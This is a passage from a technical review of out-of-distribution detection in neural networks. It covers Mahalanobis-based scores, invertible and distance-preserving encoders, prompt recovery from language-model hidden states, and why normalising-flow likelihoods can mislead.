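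Li and colleagues argue that feature-based detectors test whether an input's features are far from those in training, and that logit-based detectors test whether the classifier's prediction among the known labels is uncertain. Neither is the same as testing whether the input comes from a different distribution.

The best score depends on what a developer wants to detect. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores. Simple scores that use the class probabilities were best at detecting the classifier's mistakes on normal images. For convolutional networks, scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive as the anomalies became less similar to the training data.

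### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

The meaning of a distance also depends on the point it is measured from. Most detectors flag inputs whose features are far from the normal ones, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, flagged inputs whose features were close to a particular point. Before training, a network usually maps all inputs to features near this point. Training moves the features away from it, and moves them further for inputs that resemble the training data, so the features of unfamiliar inputs tend to stay nearby. Huang and colleagues estimated the point by averaging the features of random noise. In a network trained on faces, images with features near the point didn't show faces, and images with features further away showed increasingly clear faces.

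Unfamiliar inputs with short feature vectors can cause trouble for the Mahalanobis score. Suppose an anomaly has the features $\alpha u$, where $u$ is a direction and $\alpha$ is the length. Its score for class $c$ is

$$(\alpha u-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\alpha u-\mu_c).$$

For long vectors, the score grows roughly with $\alpha^2$. As the length shrinks to zero, the score approaches $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$, whatever the direction. An unfamiliar direction therefore has little effect on the score if the vector is short.

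Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found this problem in many large networks. The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud with the same covariance. In a high-dimensional cloud of this kind, nearly all vectors have a length close to

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)+\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, the lengths varied much more than this, both within classes and between them. Images with long vectors got high anomaly scores and images with short vectors got low ones, whether or not they were normal. Many of the anomalies had short vectors, so the detector missed them.

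Müller and Hein's solution, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length, both when estimating the means and covariance and when scoring a test input. They measured FPR@95, the share of anomalies accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images. With ImageNet as the normal data and NINCO as the anomalies, the change reduced SwinV2-B's FPR@95 from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 networks and five OOD datasets, the average FPR@95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the networks improved. One ResNet-50 improved from 95.5% to 44.5%, and without it the average reduction would be 6.6 points instead of 7.6.

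Normalisation also fixed failures on simple artificial images, such as noise and plain colours, which any detector should flag. Müller and Hein had earlier helped to create 17 tests from such images, and they counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. The ordinary Mahalanobis score failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests on three networks, and Mahalanobis++ failed none. Images with little variation tend to produce weak activations and short feature vectors, which explains why the original score missed them.

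Two of the three networks that didn't improve were vision transformers whose feature lengths were already close to what the bell-curve model predicts. For one of them, FPR@95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3%.

These results differ from Dietterich and Guyer's 2022 comparison, in which the maximum logit clearly beat the Mahalanobis score. On Müller and Hein's 44 networks, the maximum logit averaged 49.0%, worse than either version of Mahalanobis. But normalisation doesn't restore information that an encoder has discarded. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, it improved a ResNet-18's result only from 79.5% to 72.9%.

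Removing all the variation in length isn't always best. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, use an adjustable version,

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^\beta},$$

where $\beta=0$ leaves the features unchanged and $\beta=1$ gives Mahalanobis++. On 12 networks, the average FPR@95 was 37.2% for the original features, 36.0% with full normalisation and 35.3% with a value of $\beta$ chosen for each network. The gain from full normalisation was much smaller than in Müller and Hein's tests, so it depends heavily on which networks one includes.

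Janiak and colleagues choose $\beta$ using normal data alone. They multiply the number of directions in which nearby features spread out by the rate at which the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. Across networks, a lower product was associated with better detection. But to choose $\beta$ for a single network, they look for the most pronounced peak or trough in the product, so they sometimes choose a $\beta$ for which the product is high. The rule is therefore a useful heuristic that doesn't follow directly from the pattern across networks. For one of the 12 networks, it gave a worse result than full normalisation, 39.5% compared with 38.2%.

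### Neural collapse and the choice of score

The features of a trained classifier often approach a pattern called neural collapse. The features of each class contract towards their mean, and the class means move towards equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them. With three classes, the means approach an equilateral triangle. The final layer's weights also line up with the class means, and the classifier comes to predict the class with the nearest mean. Full collapse would leave no variation within classes, so $\Sigma$ would have no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance would be undefined. Real networks collapse only partially, and to different degrees.

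Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether the degree of collapse predicts which anomaly scores will work. They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on four small image datasets and computed eight measures of collapse for each network. They checked whether networks with similar measurements also had similar rankings of the scores. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.70, depending on the type of network and how they trained it, and it remained significant after they controlled for classification performance.

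Scores that compare an input with the class means or decision boundaries did better in more collapsed networks whose final-layer weights were well aligned with the class means. In less collapsed networks, scores that use gradients or reconstruction errors did better. The study doesn't establish that collapse causes these differences, because it didn't vary the degree of collapse while keeping everything else the same.

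Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also used the eight measurements to choose detectors for new networks. For each score, they trained a simple model on results from one convolutional design, VGG-13, to predict whether the score would be competitive. They then applied these models to ResNet-18 networks and shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores for each network. Regret is the difference in error between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22.

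| Anomalies | Best single fixed score | Random shortlist of the same size | Shortlist based on collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Intermediate | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the shortlist reduced regret by 36%, 36% and 65%. The reductions were larger compared with the best fixed score, at 55%, 75% and 80%, but that comparison sets the best of about eight scores against a single score, which gives even a random shortlist an advantage. A developer would still have to choose one score from the shortlist, and the regret figures assume they choose the best one.

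The method needs anomalies for the networks used to train the predictor, though not for the new network. It also doesn't transfer well to very different networks. On fine-tuned vision transformers and 47 ImageNet networks, the shortlists did about as well as random ones.

The same study only partly supports Mahalanobis++. On the small datasets, it beat the ordinary Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on vision transformers, but it was rarely among the best scores there. On ImageNet, however, it was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other.

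### Redrawing the reference data

A distance also depends on which normal examples a developer happened to collect. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measures how much an input's score varies with this reference data. The detector's score is the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean, plus a penalty for inputs unusually close to the overall mean. Lee and Kang resampled the reference images 200 times, keeping the number in each class the same, and recalculated the scores. They call the standard deviation of an input's score across these samples its verdict instability.

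Leaving aside the penalty, the instability is approximately

$$T(x)\approx\frac{\sigma_c(u)}{\sqrt{n_c}}.$$

Here $u$ is the direction from the mean of the nearest class to the input, $\sigma_c(u)$ is the standard deviation of that class's features along $u$, and $n_c$ is the number of reference examples in the class. Redrawing the examples shifts the class mean slightly. The distance to the input changes mainly with the shift along $u$, because a small shift perpendicular to $u$ barely affects it. The shift along $u$ has standard deviation $\sigma_c(u)/\sqrt{n_c}$, since the class mean is an average of $n_c$ examples.

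Suppose $\sigma_c(u)$ is 2 and the input's score is 0.2 above the threshold. With 400 reference examples, the instability is 0.1, so the score is two standard deviations from the threshold and a new reference sample would have about a 2% chance of reversing the decision. With 80 examples, the instability is 0.22 and the chance is about 19%.

With the penalty included, the formula explained between 82% and 97% of the variation in instability across several image datasets. The number of examples mattered most when class sizes were very unequal. In a set of skin-lesion images with between 80 and 4,693 reference examples per class, the formula explained 92% of the variation, but only 28% when Lee and Kang replaced each class's count with the average. A clinic could therefore get much less reproducible verdicts for inputs close to a rare lesion type, even if it has thousands of reference images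 overall.

Inputs with higher anomaly scores often had more reproducible scores. Nine of 11 common scores were negatively correlated with instability on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Anomalies very different from the training data tend to lie in directions where normal features vary little, so $\sigma_c(u)$ is small. Removing the inputs with the highest Mahalanobis scores to avoid the least reliable verdicts would leave inputs with higher instability than removing inputs at random, by about 4% on CIFAR-100 and 13% on the skin lesions.

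This result is less alarming than it sounds, because instability measures how much the score moves, and a verdict reverses only if the score crosses the threshold. An input that scores far above the threshold is unlikely to fall below it, but one that scores just above it may do so even if its instability is low. A developer can therefore find fragile verdicts by dividing the distance from the threshold by the instability. Lee and Kang measured instability only for their own detector and compared the 11 scores with that measurement, so the correlations don't show how reproducible each score's own verdicts are.

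A detector's decisions can be reproducible and still be wrong. If an encoder places dogs among the cats, a detector may accept the dogs with every new sample of reference data. A larger reference set would make the scores more stable but would not help the detector distinguish dogs from cats.

### What calibration can and cannot provide

Calibration makes a distance interpretable by converting it to the share of held-out normal inputs that are at least as far away as the test input, as in Bhuyan's method. In the two-feature example, 1.1% of normal inputs have a Mahalanobis distance of 3 or more, and 13.5% have a distance of 2 or more. A detector that flags inputs farther away than 95% of normal inputs would flag A and accept B. As long as the normal data don't change, it will keep raising false alarms on about 5% of normal inputs, whatever units the features have.

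But the result still depends on the coordinates after calibration. If we replace the first feature with its tanh, about 28% of normal inputs are at least as far from the mean as A, and about 10% are at least as far as B. A detector recalibrated to flag 5% of normal inputs would now accept both, so it would miss A at the same false-alarm rate as before.

The calibrated share is also not the probability that an input is normal. Suppose one input in a hundred is an anomaly, and a detector flags half of the anomalies and 5% of the normal inputs. Only about 9% of the flagged inputs would be anomalies. A different proportion of anomalies would change that figure without changing any input's distance.

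Calibration also doesn't reveal what is unusual about an input. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) notes that distance-based detectors, like the other main types, don't clearly explain why they flag an input. We can divide the squared distance among the features to see which contributes most, but the shares depend on the choice of axes. In the original coordinates, A's squared distance is 9, and all of it comes from the first feature. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, A's features both have a magnitude of about 2.1, and each contributes 4.5 to the same total. The named measurements in the iris data give us a good reason to prefer one set of axes, but ordinary classifier training doesn't.

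## Injective, invertible and distance-preserving encoders

If an encoder maps dogs and cats to the same features, no choice of distance or axes will separate them. Some researchers have therefore tried to restrict the encoder so that it can't merge different inputs. They often call such encoders invertible, but the word covers several properties, some much stronger than others.

### Four properties

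An encoder is approximately reconstructible if another network, called a decoder, can learn to turn $z$ back into something close to $x$. Different inputs can still have the same features. Suppose an encoder replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average brightness. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a decoder can produce nearly the original picture by giving both pixels in each pair their average. But fine black and white stripes have the same averages as plain grey, so the decoder returns grey for both images.

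A decoder's output can also look convincing because of what the decoder learned in training, even if $z$ contains little information about the input. In the extreme case, the encoder gives every input the same features, and a decoder trained on photographs of faces still outputs a face, such as the average of its training images. If $z$ records only that a person is wearing a hat, the decoder can fill in typical eyes and hair, but it would probably leave out an unusual scar on the real face.

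An injective encoder never maps two different inputs to the same representation. It therefore has an inverse on the representations it produces, but computing that inverse may be impractical. For example, suppose each input is a pair of prime numbers, smaller first, and the encoder multiplies them. Each product comes from only one pair, but if the primes have several hundred digits each, nobody knows how to recover them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

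An encoder is invertible in practice if there is a usable procedure for recovering $x$ from $z$. Cubing is an example, because we can take the cube root, but it squeezes small numbers together. The inputs 0 and 0.01 become 0 and 0.000001, so the distance between them shrinks by a factor of 10,000, and by even more for inputs closer to zero.

A bi-Lipschitz encoder can't do this. It has two positive constants, $a$ and $b$, such that for every pair of inputs

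$$a\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert E(x)-E(x')\rVert \;\le\; b\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The lower bound prevents feature collapse, in which an encoder maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features, and the upper bound prevents a trivial change to the input from moving the features far. A bi-Lipschitz encoder is injective, and an error in $z$ causes an error at most $1/a$ times as large in the recovered input.

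The order from weak to strong is only approximate. An injective encoder may not be reconstructible if decoding requires factorising large numbers, which a decoder is unlikely to learn. A bi-Lipschitz bound doesn't provide a way to compute the inverse. Having all four properties doesn't make a representation good for detection either. An encoder that returns the raw image has all of them, with $a=b=1$, but makes detection no easier.

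### Inverting a residual block

Residual networks such as ResNets consist largely of blocks that add a correction to their input:

$$F(x)=x+g(x).$$

Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, showed that a block like this is invertible and bi-Lipschitz if $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$ below 1. This means that the corrections for two inputs are never more than $L$ times as far apart as the inputs themselves. Adding the corrections can therefore bring two inputs closer together by at most $L$ times their distance:

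$$\lVert F(x)-F(x')\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert x-x'\rVert-\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert \;\ge\; (1-L)\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

By the same reasoning, the block can stretch a distance by a factor of at most $1+L$. Since $1-L$ is positive, different inputs always have different outputs.

To recover $x$ from an output $y$, we rearrange $y=x+g(x)$ as $x=y-g(x)$. The unknown $x$ is still on both sides, so we start with the guess $x_0=y$ and keep improving it:

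$$x_{k+1}=y-g(x_k).$$

Each step multiplies the error by at most $L$, because

$$\lVert x_{k+1}-x\rVert=\lVert g(x_k)-g(x)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x_k-x\rVert.$$

For example, if $g(x)=0.5x$ and $y=3$, the guesses are 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) notes that the procedure converges from any starting point, by Banach's fixed-point theorem. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes 10 steps if $L$ is 0.5, but may take 66 if $L$ is 0.9. In the experiments in *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025), 10 to 20 steps were usually enough to make the error small.

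Without the condition on $L$, the block may not be invertible. If $g(x)=-x$, for example, $L$ is exactly 1 and the block outputs zero for every input. Behrmann and colleagues keep $L$ below 1 with spectral normalisation, which estimates the most each layer's weights can stretch a vector and scales the weights down if the estimate is too high. Their invertible networks classified handwritten digits and CIFAR images about as accurately as ordinary networks did.

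The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, because the bounds for successive blocks multiply. With ten blocks and $L=0.9$, they are

$$(1-0.9)^{10}=10^{-10}\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1+0.9)^{10}\approx 613.$$

If each block of an encoder can multiply the distance between two inputs by anything from 0.1 to 1.9, then after ten blocks, two images that start one unit apart could end up a ten-billionth of a unit apart, or about 613 units apart. The 32-bit numbers common in neural networks have about seven significant digits, so rounding could erase the smaller distance. Even one block can change which of two distances is larger, since it could shrink a distance of 10 to 1 and stretch a distance of 1 to 1.9.

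A smaller $L$ gives tighter bounds. With $L=0.1$, ten blocks scale distances by a factor between 0.35 and 2.6. But a classifier often has to separate inputs that look alike, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that strict limits on stretching reduce what a network can express. These bounds are worst cases. A trained network may preserve distances much better than they guarantee, but only experiments can show whether it does.

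### Inverses that fail on unfamiliar inputs

An encoder can have an exact inverse on paper that fails on a computer. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, studied Glow, an image model made of affine coupling blocks. Such a block splits its input into two parts, leaves $x_1$ unchanged and computes

$$z_2=s(x_1)\,x_2+t(x_1).$$

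To invert the block, we subtract $t(x_1)$ and divide by $s(x_1)$. But if $s(x_1)$ is 0.1 in each of ten blocks, the network shrinks differences in $x_2$ by a factor of ten billion, and the inverse magnifies rounding errors by the same factor. These blocks have no bi-Lipschitz bounds that hold for all inputs, because the amount of stretching depends on the input.

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 was tested by encoding various images and then inverting the encodings to recover them. The inverse worked for all the CIFAR-10 images, but the reconstruction error was infinite for 37% of texture images and for every image of random noise. Residual Flow, which uses residual blocks with the constraint described above, had no infinite errors, though its average error on CIFAR-10 was larger (0.029, compared with 0.00006 for Glow).

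An inverse that works on normal data can therefore fail on anomalies. A failed inversion is also an unreliable sign of an anomaly, because Glow recovered anomalous house numbers slightly more accurately than normal CIFAR-10 images.

### DUQ, SNGP and DDU

From 2020, several detection methods used approximate versions of these constraints to prevent feature collapse. DUQ learns a centre for each class and scores an input by its distance from the nearest one. Its training loss penalises features that change too much or too little when the input changes slightly.

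SNGP uses spectral normalisation and replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, a model that becomes less certain as inputs get further from the training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) shows why it needs both changes, using a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. With spectral normalisation alone, the ordinary final layer remained confident far from the crescents. With the Gaussian process alone, the encoder placed unfamiliar points close to familiar ones, so the Gaussian process was confident about them too. With both changes, confidence fell as inputs got further from the data.

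DDU trains an ordinary residual classifier with spectral normalisation, then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and flags inputs whose features have low density. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) compared the three methods with an ordinary classifier, scored by the entropy of its class probabilities, and with an ensemble of five networks. CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution data, and the figures are AUROCs in percent, averaged over 25 runs.

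| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| DUQ | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| DDU | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Ensemble of five | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

DDU uses a single network and did about as well as the ensemble. SNGP beat the ordinary classifier on two of the three tests, and DUQ didn't beat it on any. The table doesn't show how much of DDU's success comes from spectral normalisation, because DDU also uses a different score from the ordinary classifier.

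Mukhoti and colleagues also tested the density score with handwritten digits as normal inputs and pictures of clothing as anomalies. The score separated the two groups on a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, but the groups overlapped on two older networks, LeNet and VGG-16. Those networks lack both residual connections and spectral normalisation, so either absence could explain the difference.

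Large pretrained encoders have since achieved similar results on house numbers without such constraints, as frozen DINOv2 did in Bhuyan's tests.

### Which distances the encoder preserves

Liu and colleagues assume a distance between inputs that reflects meaning, so two sentences with similar meanings are close even if many of their words differ. But spectral normalisation works with straight-line distance between the raw inputs. Adding 0.1 to each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, on a scale from 0 to 1, brightens it slightly and moves it a distance of 5.5. Turning a patch of nine black pixels white moves it only 5.2. An encoder that preserved these distances would place the slightly brightened image farther from the original than the image with an obvious white spot.

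Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, found a more basic problem with applying the residual-block result to image classifiers. The result requires the output to have as many dimensions as the input, but image classifiers reduce the number of dimensions. ResNet-18, for example, turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 512 features. They prove that no encoder with fewer output dimensions than input dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz over the whole input space.

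To see why, suppose the encoder is smooth. At any image, there are at least 2,560 independent directions in which a tiny step barely changes the 512 features. After each step, we can find another such direction and step again. By taking more, smaller steps, we can travel a fixed distance through image space while changing the features as little as we like.

Developers also tend to set looser limits in spectral normalisation than the theory allows. Smith and colleagues note that earlier methods typically let each layer stretch vectors by a factor of 3 to 6 because this worked better in practice. Limits this loose don't guarantee that a block keeps different inputs apart.

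Smith and colleagues suggest that these networks still work because they preserve differences in the coarse structure of images. When a network shrinks an image, it typically discards fine detail, as in the example with stripes and grey, but keeps broad patches of light and dark. A residual block cannot cancel out coarse differences if its correction $g$ shrinks them, so Smith and colleagues tested whether it does. On a dataset of clothing images, $g$ shrank coarse differences in every case they tested when the limit was below 1.

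However, the same condition held in at least 86% of cases in every block of a network without any spectral normalisation, so most of the effect seems to come from the network's design and ordinary training. When Smith and colleagues searched for collapse, they found pairs of very different images with nearly the same features. An encoder that preserves coarse structure can also still lose an anomaly that consists of fine detail, such as a hairline crack.

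### Uneven gains

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether these methods could identify a classifier's mistakes on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones was 0.782 for an ordinary classifier, 0.833 for SNGP and 0.673 for DDU. In simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, DDU scored 0.467, worse than guessing, while the ordinary network scored 0.854. DUQ failed to train on CIFAR-100. The methods remained competitive at detecting OOD inputs, which is a different task from detecting mistakes.

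If the constraints help by preventing collapse, stronger constraints should help more, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the constraints on handwritten digits and measured how well the uncertainty scores tracked errors as they rotated the digits. Stronger constraints correlated with worse results for DUQ (−0.83). Only MIR, which trains the encoder so that the input can be reconstructed from its output and doesn't constrain distances, clearly benefited (0.76). They also found no strong link between the strength of distance constraints and OOD detection, and suggest that the cause is the use of straight-line distance between images.

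*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) compared networks with no constraint, with residual connections only, and with both residual connections and a limit on stretching. Using both reduced feature collapse, but most of the reduction came from the residual connections. This makes sense because a residual block adds a correction to a copy of its input, so the input survives unless the correction cancels it.

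The full constraint improved OOD detection on simple datasets but made no significant difference on harder ones, such as CIFAR-100. It also reduced accuracy on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. For example, Charpentier and colleagues trained networks on ordinary digits and tested them on coloured ones. A detector needs colour information to flag unusual colours, but an encoder that has to preserve it will give the same digit different features in different colours, which can confuse a classifier that should ignore colour.

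Pretraining on ImageNet raised the average OOD detection score of DUE, a method related to SNGP, from 80.0 to 90.2 when CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution data.

### Reconstruction heads and decodable networks

Instead of limiting distances, a developer can add a decoder to the network and train the encoder to support both classification and reconstruction. Garrepalli's reconstruction experiment, which raised the oracle probe's AUROC on CIFAR-10, used the loss

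$$\mathcal{L}=\text{classification loss}+\lambda\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat x$ is the decoder's output and $\lambda$ sets the importance of reconstruction.

Dietterich warns that the group chose $\lambda$ using labelled test data, which included the anomalies, so the experiment probably overstates the benefit. The chosen values were 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for CIFAR-100, a 180-fold difference between two datasets of similar photographs. Without examples of anomalies, it isn't obvious how to choose $\lambda$. Dietterich also says that networks trained on reconstruction alone are very difficult to train, and wonders whether the classification task is needed simply to regularise the representation.

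By contrast, Charpentier and colleagues found that in toy data, features that didn't help with classification could still collapse completely when the loss included reconstruction, and reconstruction didn't improve OOD detection. This doesn't directly conflict with the earlier oracle-probe result, because an oracle probe may find information that an ordinary detector misses. Reconstruction may also have failed to help because reconstruction error gives little weight to small details. A nine-pixel spot takes up less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, so a decoder can leave it out with little increase in error.

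Wu, Goodman and Ermon, in *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs*, trained a classifier so that a shared decoder could reconstruct the input from each layer. They fed decoded images back into the classifier several times and used disagreement among the predictions as the anomaly score.

The method was trained on photographs of celebrities, excluding everyone with a particular attribute, and then tested on whether its score flagged those people. The AUROC was 0.604 for hats, 0.593 for blond hair and 0.615 for baldness. The three alternatives, including an ensemble, scored between 0.50 and 0.53, near chance. The method lost no classification accuracy, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.6 misses too much to be useful.

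The decoded images also show how a decoder fills in missing information. Wu and colleagues found that the images kept features relevant to the task, such as a hat, but varied others, such as face shape and hair colour. Testing whether $z$ contains a property would require changing that property in the input and checking whether the decoded image changes accordingly.

### Language models

Text is a harder case than images, because a language model may turn thousands of words into a single vector. The model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector, or state, at each position. In a decoder-only model, the standard design for chatbots, each state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last one can reflect the whole prompt. (The name has nothing to do with the reconstruction decoders above.)

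*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different last-token states. The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Their components must be real-analytic (roughly, very smooth), as common functions such as tanh are. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

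The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's weights. Because this function is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, which weights drawn from a continuous distribution have probability zero of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. They then show that the probability of landing in the measure-zero set stays zero under gradient descent. Since the number of possible prompts is finite, all pairs of different prompts have different last-token states with probability one.

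The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and its conclusion can't hold for every prompt on a real computer. The last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. If each takes 16 bits, there are at most $2^{65{,}536}$ states. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than states once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens, so some prompts must share a state. However, nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so ordinary texts may never share one.

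Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts in about five billion pairs. They counted a pair as a collision if its states were less than $10^{-6}$ apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the states at all its positions. SIPIT tries different first tokens until one reproduces the first state, then does the same for the second token, and so on. It uses gradients to choose the order in which it tries tokens. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. SIPIT can solve one token at a time because it has all the states. With only the last state, one might have to search over whole prompts, and they leave an efficient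 method for this to future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested another method on GPT-2 Small, again using the states at every position. For each position, they adjusted a continuous vector until it reproduced the state, then looked for a real token close to that vector. This recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with more adjustment steps and a wider search for nearby tokens. On a shared set of 100 prompts, this method recovered at most 96%, while SIPIT recovered all of them.

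Most of the errors involved common words such as "the" and "of", which have nearly identical vectors in GPT-2. These tokens have different states, so injectivity holds, but a slightly imprecise search confuses them.

Recovering text from the last state alone is much harder. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) trained decoders to reconstruct passages of up to 512 tokens from this state. For a transformer trained to predict the next token, the decoder got 5.0% of tokens right, barely more than the 4.7% for an untrained model. With an encoder trained for reconstruction, accuracy was 95.4% on passages of 256 tokens.

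Badger argues that predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier tokens, so training does little to make the model keep the rest in an accessible form. A better decoder might recover more, so the 5.0% doesn't show that the information is absent. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from their theorem that if a probe fails, it isn't because the information is missing. But a detector needs the information in a form it can use.

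### Differences that are present but tiny

Injectivity guarantees only that two representations are not identical. Two numbers drawn from a bell curve will almost surely differ, but they can be extremely close. Suppose one feature has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ on normal inputs, and anomalies have the same spread but a mean of $\delta$. Even a detector that knows exactly which feature to use has an AUROC of only

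$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below $t$. If $\delta$ is 0.001 and $\sigma$ is 1, the AUROC is 0.5003. If $\sigma$ is 0.0001, the same shift is ten standard deviations and detection is almost perfect. The distance of 0.001 between two prompts in Llama's first layer therefore can't tell us whether a detector could separate them, unless we also know how much normal prompts vary in that direction.

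In principle, an injective encoder never makes detection worse, because a detector could recover $x$ from $z$ and apply the best possible score to $x$. But the representation would contribute nothing to such a detector.

Inversion and detection also involve different kinds of variation. SIPIT compares a state with the exact states that candidate tokens would produce, and it works as long as noise is less than half the smallest gap between those states. It can recover a single changed digit in an account number because it holds the rest of the prompt fixed. An ordinary detector compares the state with those of many normal prompts that differ in topic, length and wording, and these differences can easily hide the effect of one digit.

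## Why exact densities from invertible models can mislead

An invertible encoder can be built to compute an exact probability density for every input, which ordinary encoders can't do. A detector can then flag inputs with low densities, without class labels or a choice of distance measure. In practice, such detectors often assign higher densities to anomalies than to the training data, and part of this problem would remain even if the densities were perfect.

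### How a flow computes a density

A normalising flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns data into simple random noise. Its output $z=f(x)$ has as many entries as $x$. Training pushes these entries to behave like independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of an input then follows from the change-of-variables formula,

$$\log p_X(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

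The first term is the log density of the bell curve at $z$. The second is the log of the factor by which $f$ expands volume near $x$. If $f$ stretches a small region to ten times its volume, the same probability occupies ten times as much space in $z$, so the density in $x$ is ten times the density in $z$.

Unlike a probability, a density depends on the units of measurement. Switching from metres to centimetres divides the density at every height by 100 but doesn't make any height less common.

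Developers train the flow to maximise the average log density, or log-likelihood, of the training data. Total probability must equal one, so the flow can't raise the density everywhere, and one would expect it to assign very low density to unfamiliar images.

### House numbers that look more normal than the training data

*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) recounts an unexpected finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. When Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated the test with Glow, the AUROC was 8.8%, far below chance.

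Reversing the score would fix this case but make detection fail in others. A Glow model trained on house numbers detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 98.3%, which would fall to 1.7% if the sign were reversed. With CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as anomalous, the AUROC was 51.7%, so neither sign would work.

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same behavior outside photography, in flows for speech synthesis (*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*). It seems to be uncommon in tabular data, judging by the title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026).

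### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

One explanation comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They studied flows made of affine coupling blocks, as in Glow. We can rearrange the formula for such a block as

$$z_2=s(x_1)\,\bigl(x_2-m(x_1)\bigr),$$

where $m(x_1)$ is in effect a prediction of the pixels $x_2$ from the pixels $x_1$. The block adds $\log s$ to the log density for each pixel in $x_2$, so training favours a large $s$. But a large $s$ also magnifies the prediction errors, and the bell curve gives a low density to large values of $z_2$. The flow can therefore afford a large $s$ only where its predictions are accurate.

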